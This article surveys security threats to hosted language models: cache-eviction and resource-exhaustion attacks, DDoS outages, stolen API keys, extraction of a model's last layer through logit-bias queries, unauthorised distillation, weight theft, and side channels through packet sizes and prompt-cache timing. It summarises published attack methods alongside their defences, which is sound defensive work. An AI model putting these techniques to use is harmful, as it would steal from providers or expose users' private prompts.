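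Attackers can also target the savings from prefix caching. In *Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches*, Wang and Buyya (2026) had one customer send a stream of new prompts that it never reused. To make room, the engine discarded the text that had gone unused longest, including text that another customer needed repeatedly. Only 4.92% of the second customer's text was still in the cache when requested, so the engine had to redo almost all of that customer's prefill.

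*Where the Savings Go* (2026) reports similar damage caused by accident. Its experiments used requests of 60,000 to 80,000 tokens to detect what another user had cached on a server running Llama 3.1 70B. At half load, these requests overloaded the engine and evicted the text they were meant to detect from the cache in 37% to 54% of the relevant trials. By the formula above, each request would need 20 to 26 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per number.

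| Study | On live services | In a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Slowed a translation service to several seconds | About 30 times the energy and time |
| Li and colleagues | Measured answer length only | Servers slowed and ran out of memory |
| Kumar and colleagues | Reasoning up to 46 times longer, with doctored documents | – |
| Wang and colleagues | – | First token up to 742 times later |
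| Wang and Buyya | – | Another customer's cache hits fell to 4.92% |

### Traffic floods and documented downtime

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, thousands of hijacked machines send traffic to one target at once. The traffic doesn't have to contain a valid prompt, because it overwhelms the network edge or the gateway before it reaches a model.

OpenAI suffered the best-documented case in November 2023. According to *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI*, ChatGPT went down for about 90 minutes on the morning of 8 November. In its log for that day and the next, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), OpenAI attributed recurring outages to an abnormal traffic pattern "reflective of a DDoS attack". It closed the incident after 25 hours, but the log doesn't give the total downtime. US prosecutors later charged two Sudanese brothers with running the group Anonymous Sudan, which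 the prosecutors blame for 35,000 attacks in a year. Stars and Stripes (2024) lists OpenAI among the companies whose pages the group allegedly knocked offline.

The Chinese company DeepSeek also went offline soon after it became famous in January 2025. It blamed "large-scale malicious attacks". According to Data Privacy + Security Insider, the claim that these were DDoS attacks is speculation.

Ordinary traffic floods have caused more documented downtime than prompts crafted to overload a server, which, as far as published records show, have disabled only researchers' own servers. Those records are incomplete, because a provider could mistake an attack that triggers very long answers for heavy use, and companies don't always explain their outages. DeepSeek gave no cause for its longest outage, which lasted over seven hours, according to The Free Press Journal's *China's AI Chatbot DeepSeek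 Suffers Longest Outage*.

Cloudflare, which sells protection against traffic floods, reported that attack traffic against AI companies rose by as much as 347% in September 2025 from the month before. This figure counts traffic that Cloudflare handled and does not show that any service went down. In the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare found that 96% of network-level attacks ended within ten minutes, too soon for a person to respond, so providers must rely on automatic filters.

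These filters can also cause an outage. On 23 July 2026, a maintenance error at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers cut off traffic to a region. Services began to recover at 11:16 a.m., but the provider's automated DDoS protection then started dropping legitimate traffic in other regions, and services did not fully recover until about 2:26 p.m. This prolonged the disruption by up to three hours, twice the length of the ChatGPT outage on the morning of 8 November 2023.

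Failures that involve no attacker cause more downtime than either kind of attack. On 3 September 2026, faults disrupted services at OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI within hours of each other, and some Grok services were affected for about three and a half hours, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that the number of days with unusually many user complaints about four AI apps rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 a year later, and links these days to rapid growth, cloud failures and more complex workloads.

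### Stolen keys

Anyone who copies the access key that a customer's programs send with each request can run the model at the customer's expense. Security companies call this LLMjacking or token jacking.

Thieves find keys in public code repositories and badly protected file stores, or take them from developers' machines with malicious software packages. One theft can yield many keys. KPMG's *AI's Emerging Threat* describes how a group compromised the LiteLLM gateway software, which has over 95 million downloads a month.

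The thieves then sell access to the models. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes "transfer stations", grey-market services that offer well-known models at a fraction of the official price. These services pass customers' requests to the real provider and rotate through a stock of keys, many stolen. Sysdig describes Operation Bizarre Bazaar, a campaign from early 2026, as the first case in which researchers could identify both the marketplace and the people behind it.

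The reported losses are large for the victims. Unit 42 handled cases in which a transfer station began using a leaked key within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone stopped it. In IBM's *LLMjacking*, a small startup that usually spent $180 a month was billed $82,000 for two days. Neither source names the victims, and Unit 42's parent company sells protection against such thefts, so these cases don't show how common large losses are. Unit 42 says victims are unlikely to recover the money because the provider delivered the tokens it billed for.

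Default billing arrangements contribute to losses on this scale. Many providers don't limit an account's usage, to avoid interrupting customers whose needs vary, and they bill at the end of a cycle. A customer who doesn't monitor usage may learn of the theft only from the invoice.

### Defences and what they cost honest users

A provider's first defence is to limit tokens per minute as well as requests. The ten prompts a minute that Li and colleagues sent would pass many request limits. A gateway can count a prompt's tokens when it arrives, but it can't count the answer's tokens until the model has generated them. If the gateway counts the longest answer the customer allows against the limit in advance, it turns away legitimate customers who set a high maximum but need only a few lines. If it counts the answer afterwards, a burst of requests for long answers can get through before the limit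 takes effect.

Token counts also don't measure how long a request holds memory, so Wang and colleagues suggest a quota on each customer's share of the KV cache. Attackers can open several accounts, so any such limit has to apply to the person or company behind them. Enforcing it may require identity or payment checks for every customer.

Capping answer length limits the damage from a single request, but a cap low enough to stop an attack may be too low for normal use. On the four-card server that Li and colleagues tested, a cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and the service still slowed markedly at 256. Only a cap of 128 tokens, about a paragraph, kept it stable, though a stronger server could allow a higher cap. With a reasoning model, a cap can also cut off the hidden reasoning before the answer begins, and the customer may then pay for an empty reply.

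Fair scheduling worked better in the same study. Li and colleagues paused each request after 1,024 output tokens and sent it to the back of the queue, which kept the service running under an attack by a single user. But the repeated interruptions slowed honest users' long tasks, such as mathematical problems, and several attackers acting together could still clog the queue. A server can also let small requests overtake a large one that doesn't fit, which removes most of the blockage that Fill and Squeeze depends on, but an honest user with a long document may then wait indefinitely.

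A provider can protect cached text by giving each customer a fixed share of the cache, but a share then goes unused whenever its owner is idle. PrefixShield, built by Wang and Buyya, avoids most of this waste. It counts the new cache blocks each customer creates against an allowance and, when space runs out, evicts blocks from customers who have exceeded theirs. The victim's cache hit rate rose from 4.92% to 84.87%, and a customer could still use nearly the whole cache when the others were idle.

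Admission control means refusing or delaying new requests before memory runs out. The safest version reserves room for the longest possible answer to each request. With a cap of 4,096 tokens and an average answer of 410, about 90% of that reserve would go unused, so the provider would serve fewer people with the same chips. A looser rule lets in more requests, but the server occasionally has to evict one. Customers whose requests are refused see an error, and automatic retries from their programs can add to the overload.

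Filters that look for suspicious prompts or answers have performed poorly. Li and colleagues tested a detector that stops answers with many repeated phrases. It withstood only several tens of malicious prompts and slowed the service even at the start of the attack. Filters for garbled text miss the prompts of Fill and Squeeze, which read like ordinary questions. Kumar and colleagues found that existing defences against planted puzzles mostly failed or made the model worse at its task.

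Customers can limit the cost of a stolen key with a spending cap, and Unit 42 also recommends alerts for unusual usage. However, once a thief uses up the budget, the customer's own application stops working. Giving each application its own key and cap limits the outage to one application. IBM mentions thefts that exceeded spending caps, and Unit 42 warns that an intruder with a privileged developer account can remove the caps and switch off the alerts.

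Short-lived keys give a thief less time to use them, but the application must keep obtaining new ones and loses access to the model if the system that issues them fails. Unit 42 also advises companies to restrict the networks from which a key works, where the provider allows it. This prevents a transfer station from using the key from its own servers, but it also blocks employees working outside the company's network.

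## Can the model itself be stolen?

A thief who steals an access key can use a model only until the owner cancels the key. Stealing the model itself has a more lasting effect, and an attacker can try it in three ways. They can copy the file of weights, which gives them the whole model but requires a break-in or an insider. With only a customer account, they can try to calculate some of the weights from numbers that the public interface returns. They can also use such an account to collect the model's answers in bulk and try to train their own model to imitate them, which doesn't reveal any weights.

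### Calculating weights from the model's scores

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The scores come from one multiplication:

scores = W × h

Here h is the hidden vector, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, and W is the model's last layer of weights. The list of scores, one for each possible token, is much longer than h. In LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, there are 32,000 scores, while h has 8,192 numbers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this difference in length to extract W from commercial models.

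Suppose that a tiny model has four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, a and b, and that W turns these into the scores a, b, a + b and 2a − b. A customer sends three prompts and sees only the last column of this table:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| 2 | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 5, 5 | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

The third list of scores is twice the first plus the second. Any further prompt will also give a mixture of the first two lists, because the model has only two numbers to build its scores from. The rank is the smallest number of lists from which all the others can be mixed. Here it is two, so the customer has learned the size of the hidden vector.

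The customer has also nearly learned W. The first two lists of scores, set side by side, equal W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two table of hidden numbers. The customer would need only that table to work out the exact weights.

Rounding errors in real scores make every list look slightly independent of the rest. Carlini and colleagues therefore measured how much each independent direction contributed to the collected scores and looked for a sharp drop. The method estimated a hidden size of 2,047 for Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose actual hidden size is 2,048. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model used only 757 of its dimensions.

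Commercial interfaces didn't return full lists of scores. OpenAI's gave only the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bonus to the scores of chosen tokens to steer the model's wording. A large enough bonus pushed any token into the top five, where the researchers could compare its score with that of a fixed reference token and subtract the bonus. Each query revealed four scores this way, and the researchers rebuilt the full list for a prompt over many queries.

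| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the tests and confirmed that all five sizes were correct. Carlini and colleagues deleted the data afterwards.

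The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, it would have about 262 million weights (32,000 × 8,192), or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to reach the layers underneath, because the model applies nonlinear functions between them, and they know of no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. However, the hidden size gives some indication of a model's total size, which companies often keep secret. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) treats the theft of a whole model as a mathematical problem, but for a much simpler class of models that includes the hidden Markov models used in early language processing.

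The researchers warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One remedy in the paper is to refuse any request that both applies a bonus and asks for probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding the probabilities altogether doesn't stop it, because an attacker can still find out how large a bonus a token needs to come first. This takes 3.7 queries per score instead of a quarter of a query.

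### Training an imitation on the answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Companies do this routinely with their own models. Toner (2026) points out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Google makes its fast and cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Toner heads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

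The developer of a student model still has to build and train it, and the result isn't a copy of the teacher. The developer mostly uses the teacher's answers as training data for particular skills. According to Toner, distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of the work. The most useful data is the teacher's hidden reasoning.

In February 2026, three US companies accused others of doing this without permission. OpenAI told a US House committee in a memo that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Just Security, a law and policy site, quotes OpenAI's allegation in the memo that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically and reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers. On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described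 a campaign to make Gemini reveal its reasoning in languages other than English. Google named no culprit and attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers worldwide.

Anthropic has published the most detail, starting with *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) in February. In June, it wrote to US senators about operators linked to Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). In September, it accused seven Chinese companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and gave figures for five of them. In this table, an exchange is one request and its answer.

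| Disclosure | Accused | Accounts | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | Not named | – | Over 100,000 prompts |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | About 24,000 | 150,000, 3.4 million and 13 million |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | About 25,000 | 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 in one of two pools | 151 million, May to July |
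| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | 23 million, May to July |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | – | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 273 in one ten-day operation | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | 400,000 in 20 days |

The two counts for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together.

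Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and most of this traffic came through resellers like the transfer stations that Unit 42 described. Anthropic says that MiniMax ran its own reseller through a shell company. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' work, and kept the exchanges for training. One request that DeepSeek forwarded contained live credentials for a Russian government database. Another lab, which Anthropic doesn't name, sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for exposing Claude's reasoning, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

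Anthropic traced the February campaigns through network addresses, shared infrastructure and details in the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic holds the logs. It also competes with the accused companies and supports export controls on chips, so it has reasons to present the campaigns as large and harmful. But three rival US companies have reported the same practice. Toner thinks its importance is easy to exaggerate but says there is strong evidence that it happens.

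### Theft or ordinary competition

How much the imitators gained is much less clear. In April, Toner judged it unlikely that distillation was the main reason Chinese developers keep up with American ones, and warned against policies that assume Chinese developers only steal. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026) took the opposite view, describing distillation as the "critical core" of the accused companies' development work. The advisory infers this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But while the number of requests shows how hard a company tried, it doesn't show how much of its model's ability came from the answers.

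The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both came out after mid-2025. Its claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3 is disputed as well. In July, researchers had pointed to a lack of evidence that K3 was a product of distillation, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. The advisory asserts that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for K3, but Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign, from the same month, mentions Opus models and not Fable 5.

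*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports the Chinese government's response on the companies' behalf. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the US allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures. Alibaba had not replied to the same newspaper's questions in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, who said that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list of accused companies in September.

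Google calls unauthorised distillation intellectual property theft. Legally, it is at least a breach of contract, because the providers' terms forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. Toner adds that it might count as improper acquisition of a trade secret if it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data. The provider keeps its model but loses part of its lead over competitors, and its other customers generally notice nothing. Anthropic also alleges that accounts were opened with stolen cards and keys. That is fraud whatever the answers are used for, and the ministry's argument that distillation is common practice is no defence to it.

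Providers have found it hard to stop imitation without hurting honest customers, because each request may look innocent and only the pattern across many accounts reveals the campaign. Banning accounts works only briefly. When Anthropic closed one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic moved to another. Anthropic now also asks customers whose activity looks suspicious to prove their identity, shows summaries instead of Claude's full reasoning, and stops new accounts from editing the text that precedes that reasoning.

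The US agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected imitators, so that the answers are less useful for training. Google already uses defences that can weaken a student model. If a provider suspects the wrong customer, that customer will pay for worse answers without knowing it.

### Copying the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't have to train an imitation. Toner estimates that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes, which is a lot of data, but a determined intruder could steal it. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to US labs. None of the thefts Toner lists involved a leading model's weights.

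Nevo and colleagues, in RAND's report on securing weights, grade a company's protection by the attacker it ought to stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

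*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the highest security level, Security Level 5, into requirements. It assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. Companies are probably far from that level. Some developers have kept model weights on researchers' laptops, according to FAR.AI's talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the level.

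The companies' public commitments are more modest. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at non-state attackers. They included a requirement that two people approve access to the weights and a limit on outbound bandwidth. The 2025 version of Google's safety framework recommends particular RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities.

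Model files are so large that a bandwidth limit can slow a theft enough to give the company time to notice, though it doesn't prevent the theft. A thief who can send 100 megabits per second needs about 22 hours to copy out a one-terabyte model. At 1 megabit per second, the same theft takes about 93 days, and a three-terabyte model takes more than nine months.

Such limits are practical because a model's answers contain very little data. At four bytes of text per token, the 400,000 tokens per second from Epoch AI's 72-chip rack come to 1.6 megabytes, or roughly 13 megabits, per second. If the limit were set at that rate, a thief who could use all of it would need about a week to extract a terabyte. But a site with 100 such racks legitimately needs 100 times as much bandwidth, and a thief who could use all of that would finish in under two hours. A large site therefore has to limit each machine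 separately or inspect outgoing data.

The bandwidth limit also has to apply only at the site's outer edge, because loading a new copy of a 500-gigabyte model inside the site would take 46 days at 1 megabit per second. The company needs a fast route for sending new models to other sites too, and must guard that route by other means. Bandwidth limits can't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the site.

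They don't protect secrets that fit in a message. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) counts 44 ways to steal the methods behind a model, and notes that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of those methods. According to Toner, an intruder who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 took information of this kind.

### Why inference makes protection harder

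A company can protect a stored model by encrypting the file, keeping the key elsewhere and disconnecting the machine, but it can't do any of this for long if it wants to sell the model's answers. The chips multiply by the actual weights, so the engine has to decrypt them and hold them in memory for as long as the model is in service. The engine also processes text and images from strangers, and a software break-in of the kind described earlier would let an intruder run code where the weights are held.

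Each additional copy of the model increases the risk of theft, because every server that runs it needs either the weights or permission to fetch them. The control plane also needs that permission, because it starts new copies without a person approving each one. Requiring two people to approve access works well for a researcher downloading the weights, but a provider can't do this every time a server restarts.

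Providers run some of their servers on chips rented from cloud companies, whose staff control the buildings and can reach the hardware. Anthropic has agreed to take computing capacity from SpaceX, a competitor. Chips that encrypt their memory and attest to the software they run can keep the hardware's owner from reading the weights directly, but the provider still relies on that owner to secure the building and replace the disks.

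If a provider lets customers run a model on their own machines, it must also trust the customers' employees not to leak it. In January 2024, a model that resembled the French company Mistral's private ones appeared on a public website. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

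## Can outsiders learn what a user asked?

An outsider can learn something about users' prompts and the model's answers without getting into a server or breaking any encryption. Someone watching the network can measure the size and timing of the packets that carry an answer, and another customer can measure how quickly the server responds to their own prompts. Both methods exploit a side channel, which leaks information through size, timing or similar effects rather than through the output itself.

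### What encrypted packets give away

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the text of a message but adds only a small, constant number of bytes to its length. If a chatbot streams its answer with each token in its own packet, an observer can subtract that constant from each packet's size to get the number of characters in each token. For example, the sentence "I have an itchy rash." would give the lengths 1, 5, 3, 6, 5 and 1 if each word is one token that includes the space before it.

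Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, described this leak and found it at OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Cloudflare, among others. Token lengths alone leave many possibilities. Even "She has a … and a …", with a four-letter and a five-letter noun missing, has nearly 800,000 grammatical completions. But chatbots write predictably, especially in their opening sentences. The researchers trained one language model to guess an answer's first sentence from its token lengths, and a second to guess each later sentence from its token lengths and the previous guess.

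The attack recovered the topic of 54.5% of first sentences in 10,000 GPT-4 answers and came very close to the meaning of 29%. The paper's abstract presents these figures as results for whole responses, but the rates for whole responses were 38% and 5%. The standard for recovering a topic was also low. One reconstruction mentioning foods that help with weight loss and inflammation counted as a success, although the real answer was about mental focus and productivity. The success rate for first sentences ranged from 18% to 53% on traffic captured from four OpenAI and Microsoft services.

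### Whisper Leak

Recognising a topic is easier than reconstructing text, and may be all a censor or investigator wants. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) at Microsoft tested topic recognition on 28 commercially hosted models. The observer, who could be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on a café's Wi-Fi, saw only the sizes of the encrypted records in an answer and the time between them.

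The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about one sensitive subject, the legality of money laundering. They sent each version to each model 100 times, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They then trained three kinds of classifier on the recorded traffic: a set of decision trees, a recurrent neural network and a small language model. They tested the classifiers on 20 versions of the question that they had not used in training.

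A classifier's recall is the share of money-laundering conversations that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about money laundering. The overall score averages precision over all levels of recall. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. Packet sizes contributed most to the scores, since classifiers that used only timing averaged about 71%.

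Those scores come from data in which nearly half the conversations were about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or therefore also calculated precision assuming 10,000 unrelated conversations for every relevant one.

| Model | Overall score | Precision at 5% recall | At 20% recall | At 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
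| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

A classifier with a score of 98% can be wrong about nine in ten of the conversations it flags. Suppose a network operator watches a million conversations with GPT-4.1 mini, and 100 of them are about money laundering. At 50% recall, the classifier finds 50 of these. If it also wrongly flags one in every 2,343 of the other conversations, it raises about 427 false alarms. Only 50 of the 477 flagged conversations are then about money laundering, which gives the 10.5% in the table.

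The number 2,343 is a fifth of the 11,716 unrelated questions, so the 10.5% apparently reflects a single false alarm in a test set of that size. By the same reasoning, a precision of 100% means the classifier raised no false alarms in about 2,343 unrelated conversations, which is too few to establish how it would perform on millions. A classifier that wrongly flags one unrelated conversation in 2,343 would still pass such a test without a false alarm more than a third of the time, and its real precision at 5% recall would be about 1%. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading, though they point out that the results were consistent across many models.

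The experiment also tested detection of variants of one question rather than a whole subject. Few random Quora questions resemble that question, but real traffic includes closer ones, such as accountants asking about tax law and students asking about fraud. However, a real observer could collect more training data, which improved every classifier in the study, and could wait for the same person to trigger several alarms.

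### Whether the fixes hold

The simplest defence is padding, in which the server adds a random number of meaningless characters to each packet. Cloudflare adopted it after Weiss and colleagues' disclosure. McDonald and Bar Or warned providers from June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while several others declined or never replied. In a test of Microsoft's padding on GPT-4o mini, the classifier's score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%. The researchers judged that this probably made the attack impractical with current techniques.

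Padding works less well when the engine uses speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The engine keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one the large model rejects, so predictable text comes out in larger groups than surprising text. An observer can infer the size of each group from packet sizes or from the bursts and pauses between packets. Padding every token to the same length doesn't hide the group size, because a packet with three tokens is still larger than a packet with one. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) reports that an observer could still match this padded traffic to a known prompt more than half the time. Without the padding, accuracy exceeds 90%, according to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey that classes the leak as mainly one of packet size and only partly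 one of timing.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, checked how widely services had adopted the defences. They sent several services medical and legal questions, covering ten topics in each field, and trained a classifier to identify the topic from the traffic. The classifier first used only the number of tokens in each group, then the lengths as well. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

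| Service | Groups only: medical, legal | Groups and lengths: medical, legal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | 73%, 55% | 98%, 93% |
| DeepSeek's programming interface | 73%, 54% | 94%, 89% |
| GPT-4o's programming interface | 11%, 10% | 73%, 81% |
| A chatbot built on GPT-4o | 11%, 11% | 92%, 89% |

In simulations, padding hid the lengths, and the observer's accuracy was then roughly that in the "groups only" column. Padding would therefore protect GPT-4o's users almost completely but not DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek's models predict several tokens at once, which leaks group sizes much as speculative decoding does.

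The last row of the table points to a wider problem, which is that a provider's padding or grouping of packets protects them only as far as the application's server. That server unpacks them and usually streams the text to the user one token at a time, so an observer on the user's Wi-Fi sees a stream without that protection. Zhang and colleagues found full protection only in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which large providers run themselves. Common tools for building chatbots had no setting for padding. The two studies disagree about OpenAI's programming interface. McDonald and Bar Or report that it has padding, while Zhang and colleagues knew only of Cloudflare padding such traffic.

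NetEcho also tried to reconstruct whole conversations. The researchers say they recovered about 70% of the information in each of 1,200 conversations, using $55 in model fees and a few hundred hours of GPU time. Reconstruction added little for the medical questions. These followed a template, so the sample questions that the program retrieved from its own collection already scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity to the real ones, and reconstruction raised this to at most 0.96. For the more varied legal questions, similarity rose from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58. The attacker needs access to the same application and a good idea of what its users ask.

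More recent work confirms the leak but doesn't test the providers' fixes. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 conversations with ten open models on their own server. Using only the packets, a classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and sorted prompts into six categories, such as summarising or coding, with 76.7% accuracy. The observer knew all the possible models and categories in advance, and the conversations used only 60 different prompts.

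### Answers that come too quickly

Prefix caching also leaks information, because a reply starts sooner when the opening of its prompt is already in the cache. If customers share a cache, a fast response to a prompt a customer has never sent suggests that someone else recently sent the same opening.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024. From a victim account, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. From an attacker account, they then sent a prompt that began with the same 95% and timed how long the first token of the reply took to arrive. They repeated this 250 times and also timed 250 random prompts that couldn't be in any cache.

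The researchers compared the two sets of response times with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which tracks the share of replies in each set that had arrived by each point in time and finds the largest gap between the two shares. Without caching, the sets should differ only by chance. The researchers took a gap as evidence of caching only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests. With this many measurements, that requires a gap of roughly 27 percentage points.

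Seven of the eight providers that cached prompts shared a cache among unrelated customers: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, this affected only a model that turns text into numbers for searching. Its chat model shared a cache only within each customer's organisation, as OpenAI's documentation stated. After Gu and colleagues warned the providers, at least five made changes, such as separating the caches or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI closed the leak. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found that all three kept each account's cache separate.

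### Rebuilding a prompt from the cache

A cache test can confirm a guess about how a prompt begins, so an attacker could in principle guess a whole prompt one token at a time. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) demonstrated this on a laboratory server. Gu and colleagues couldn't reproduce it on commercial services because one extra cached token changed the response time too little. Each guess also enters the cache, so measuring the same guess again can't confirm it. They point out that the laboratory attack had no network delays, cleared the cache between measurements and still needed more than 200 measurements per token.

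A later attack, PromptPeek, needs less precise timing. Some engines first serve the waiting request whose opening matches the most cached text. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) explains that an attacker can therefore tell which guess matched from the order of the answers. *From Models to Services* reports that the attack exploits cache sharing in vLLM and SGLang. Guessing is easiest when the attacker already knows most of the text. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes such a case, a standard form in which only a name or date is missing.

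Resellers have reopened this leak on commercial services. A reseller such as OpenRouter often sends all its customers' requests to a provider under one account, so the provider treats them as one customer and lets them share a cache. Fahey found that Groq's cache matched another person's prompt in every test through OpenRouter, and in none when each person used Groq directly. For OpenAI's model the figure was 4.8%. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code, but didn't reply after Fahey gave it access.

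In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) found the same cache sharing for 12 of the 28 OpenRouter models they tested, which carried about a third of the traffic they sampled from. Providers charge less for cached tokens and report their number with each reply, so an attacker can read that number instead of timing the reply. On one route to a Grok model, the researchers used this count to recover eight secret words in a row from a second account of their own.

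That success depended on the researchers knowing the text before the secret and having only four candidates for each word. The experiment took 258 requests. With 2,048 candidates per word, the same method would need 98,370. When they tried eight candidates per word, they had to stop two attempts because one reply in each missed the cache. The researchers in these studies tested only their own accounts, so none of them read a stranger's prompt on a commercial service.

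### What the defences cost

| Defence | Measured effect | Cost | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Score on GPT-4o mini fell from 97.5% to 92.9% | About 6% to 14% more data (estimate) | Cloudflare, OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Grouping five tokens | From 98.2% to 94.8% | A tenth of a second between updates (estimate) | Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, with groups of various sizes |
| Dummy packets | From 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic | – |
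| Separate caches | Ends sharing between accounts | First token 2.3% to 38.9% later | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek |
| Sharing only public text | No private text shared, in a simulation | 1.7% to 2.5% more | – |

The padding estimate uses packet sizes that Zhang and colleagues recorded at DeepSeek, where each token came with 102 or 264 bytes of other data, so fifteen extra characters add little. The grouping estimate assumes 50 tokens per second. At that speed, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 tokens at a time, would update the screen about once a second. McDonald and Bar Or suspect that providers group tokens for convenience rather than privacy. Grouping five tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried, with GPT-4o mini an unexplained exception. If no one is watching the answer appear, a program can turn off streaming with little loss, but outsiders can still see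 the answer's total size.

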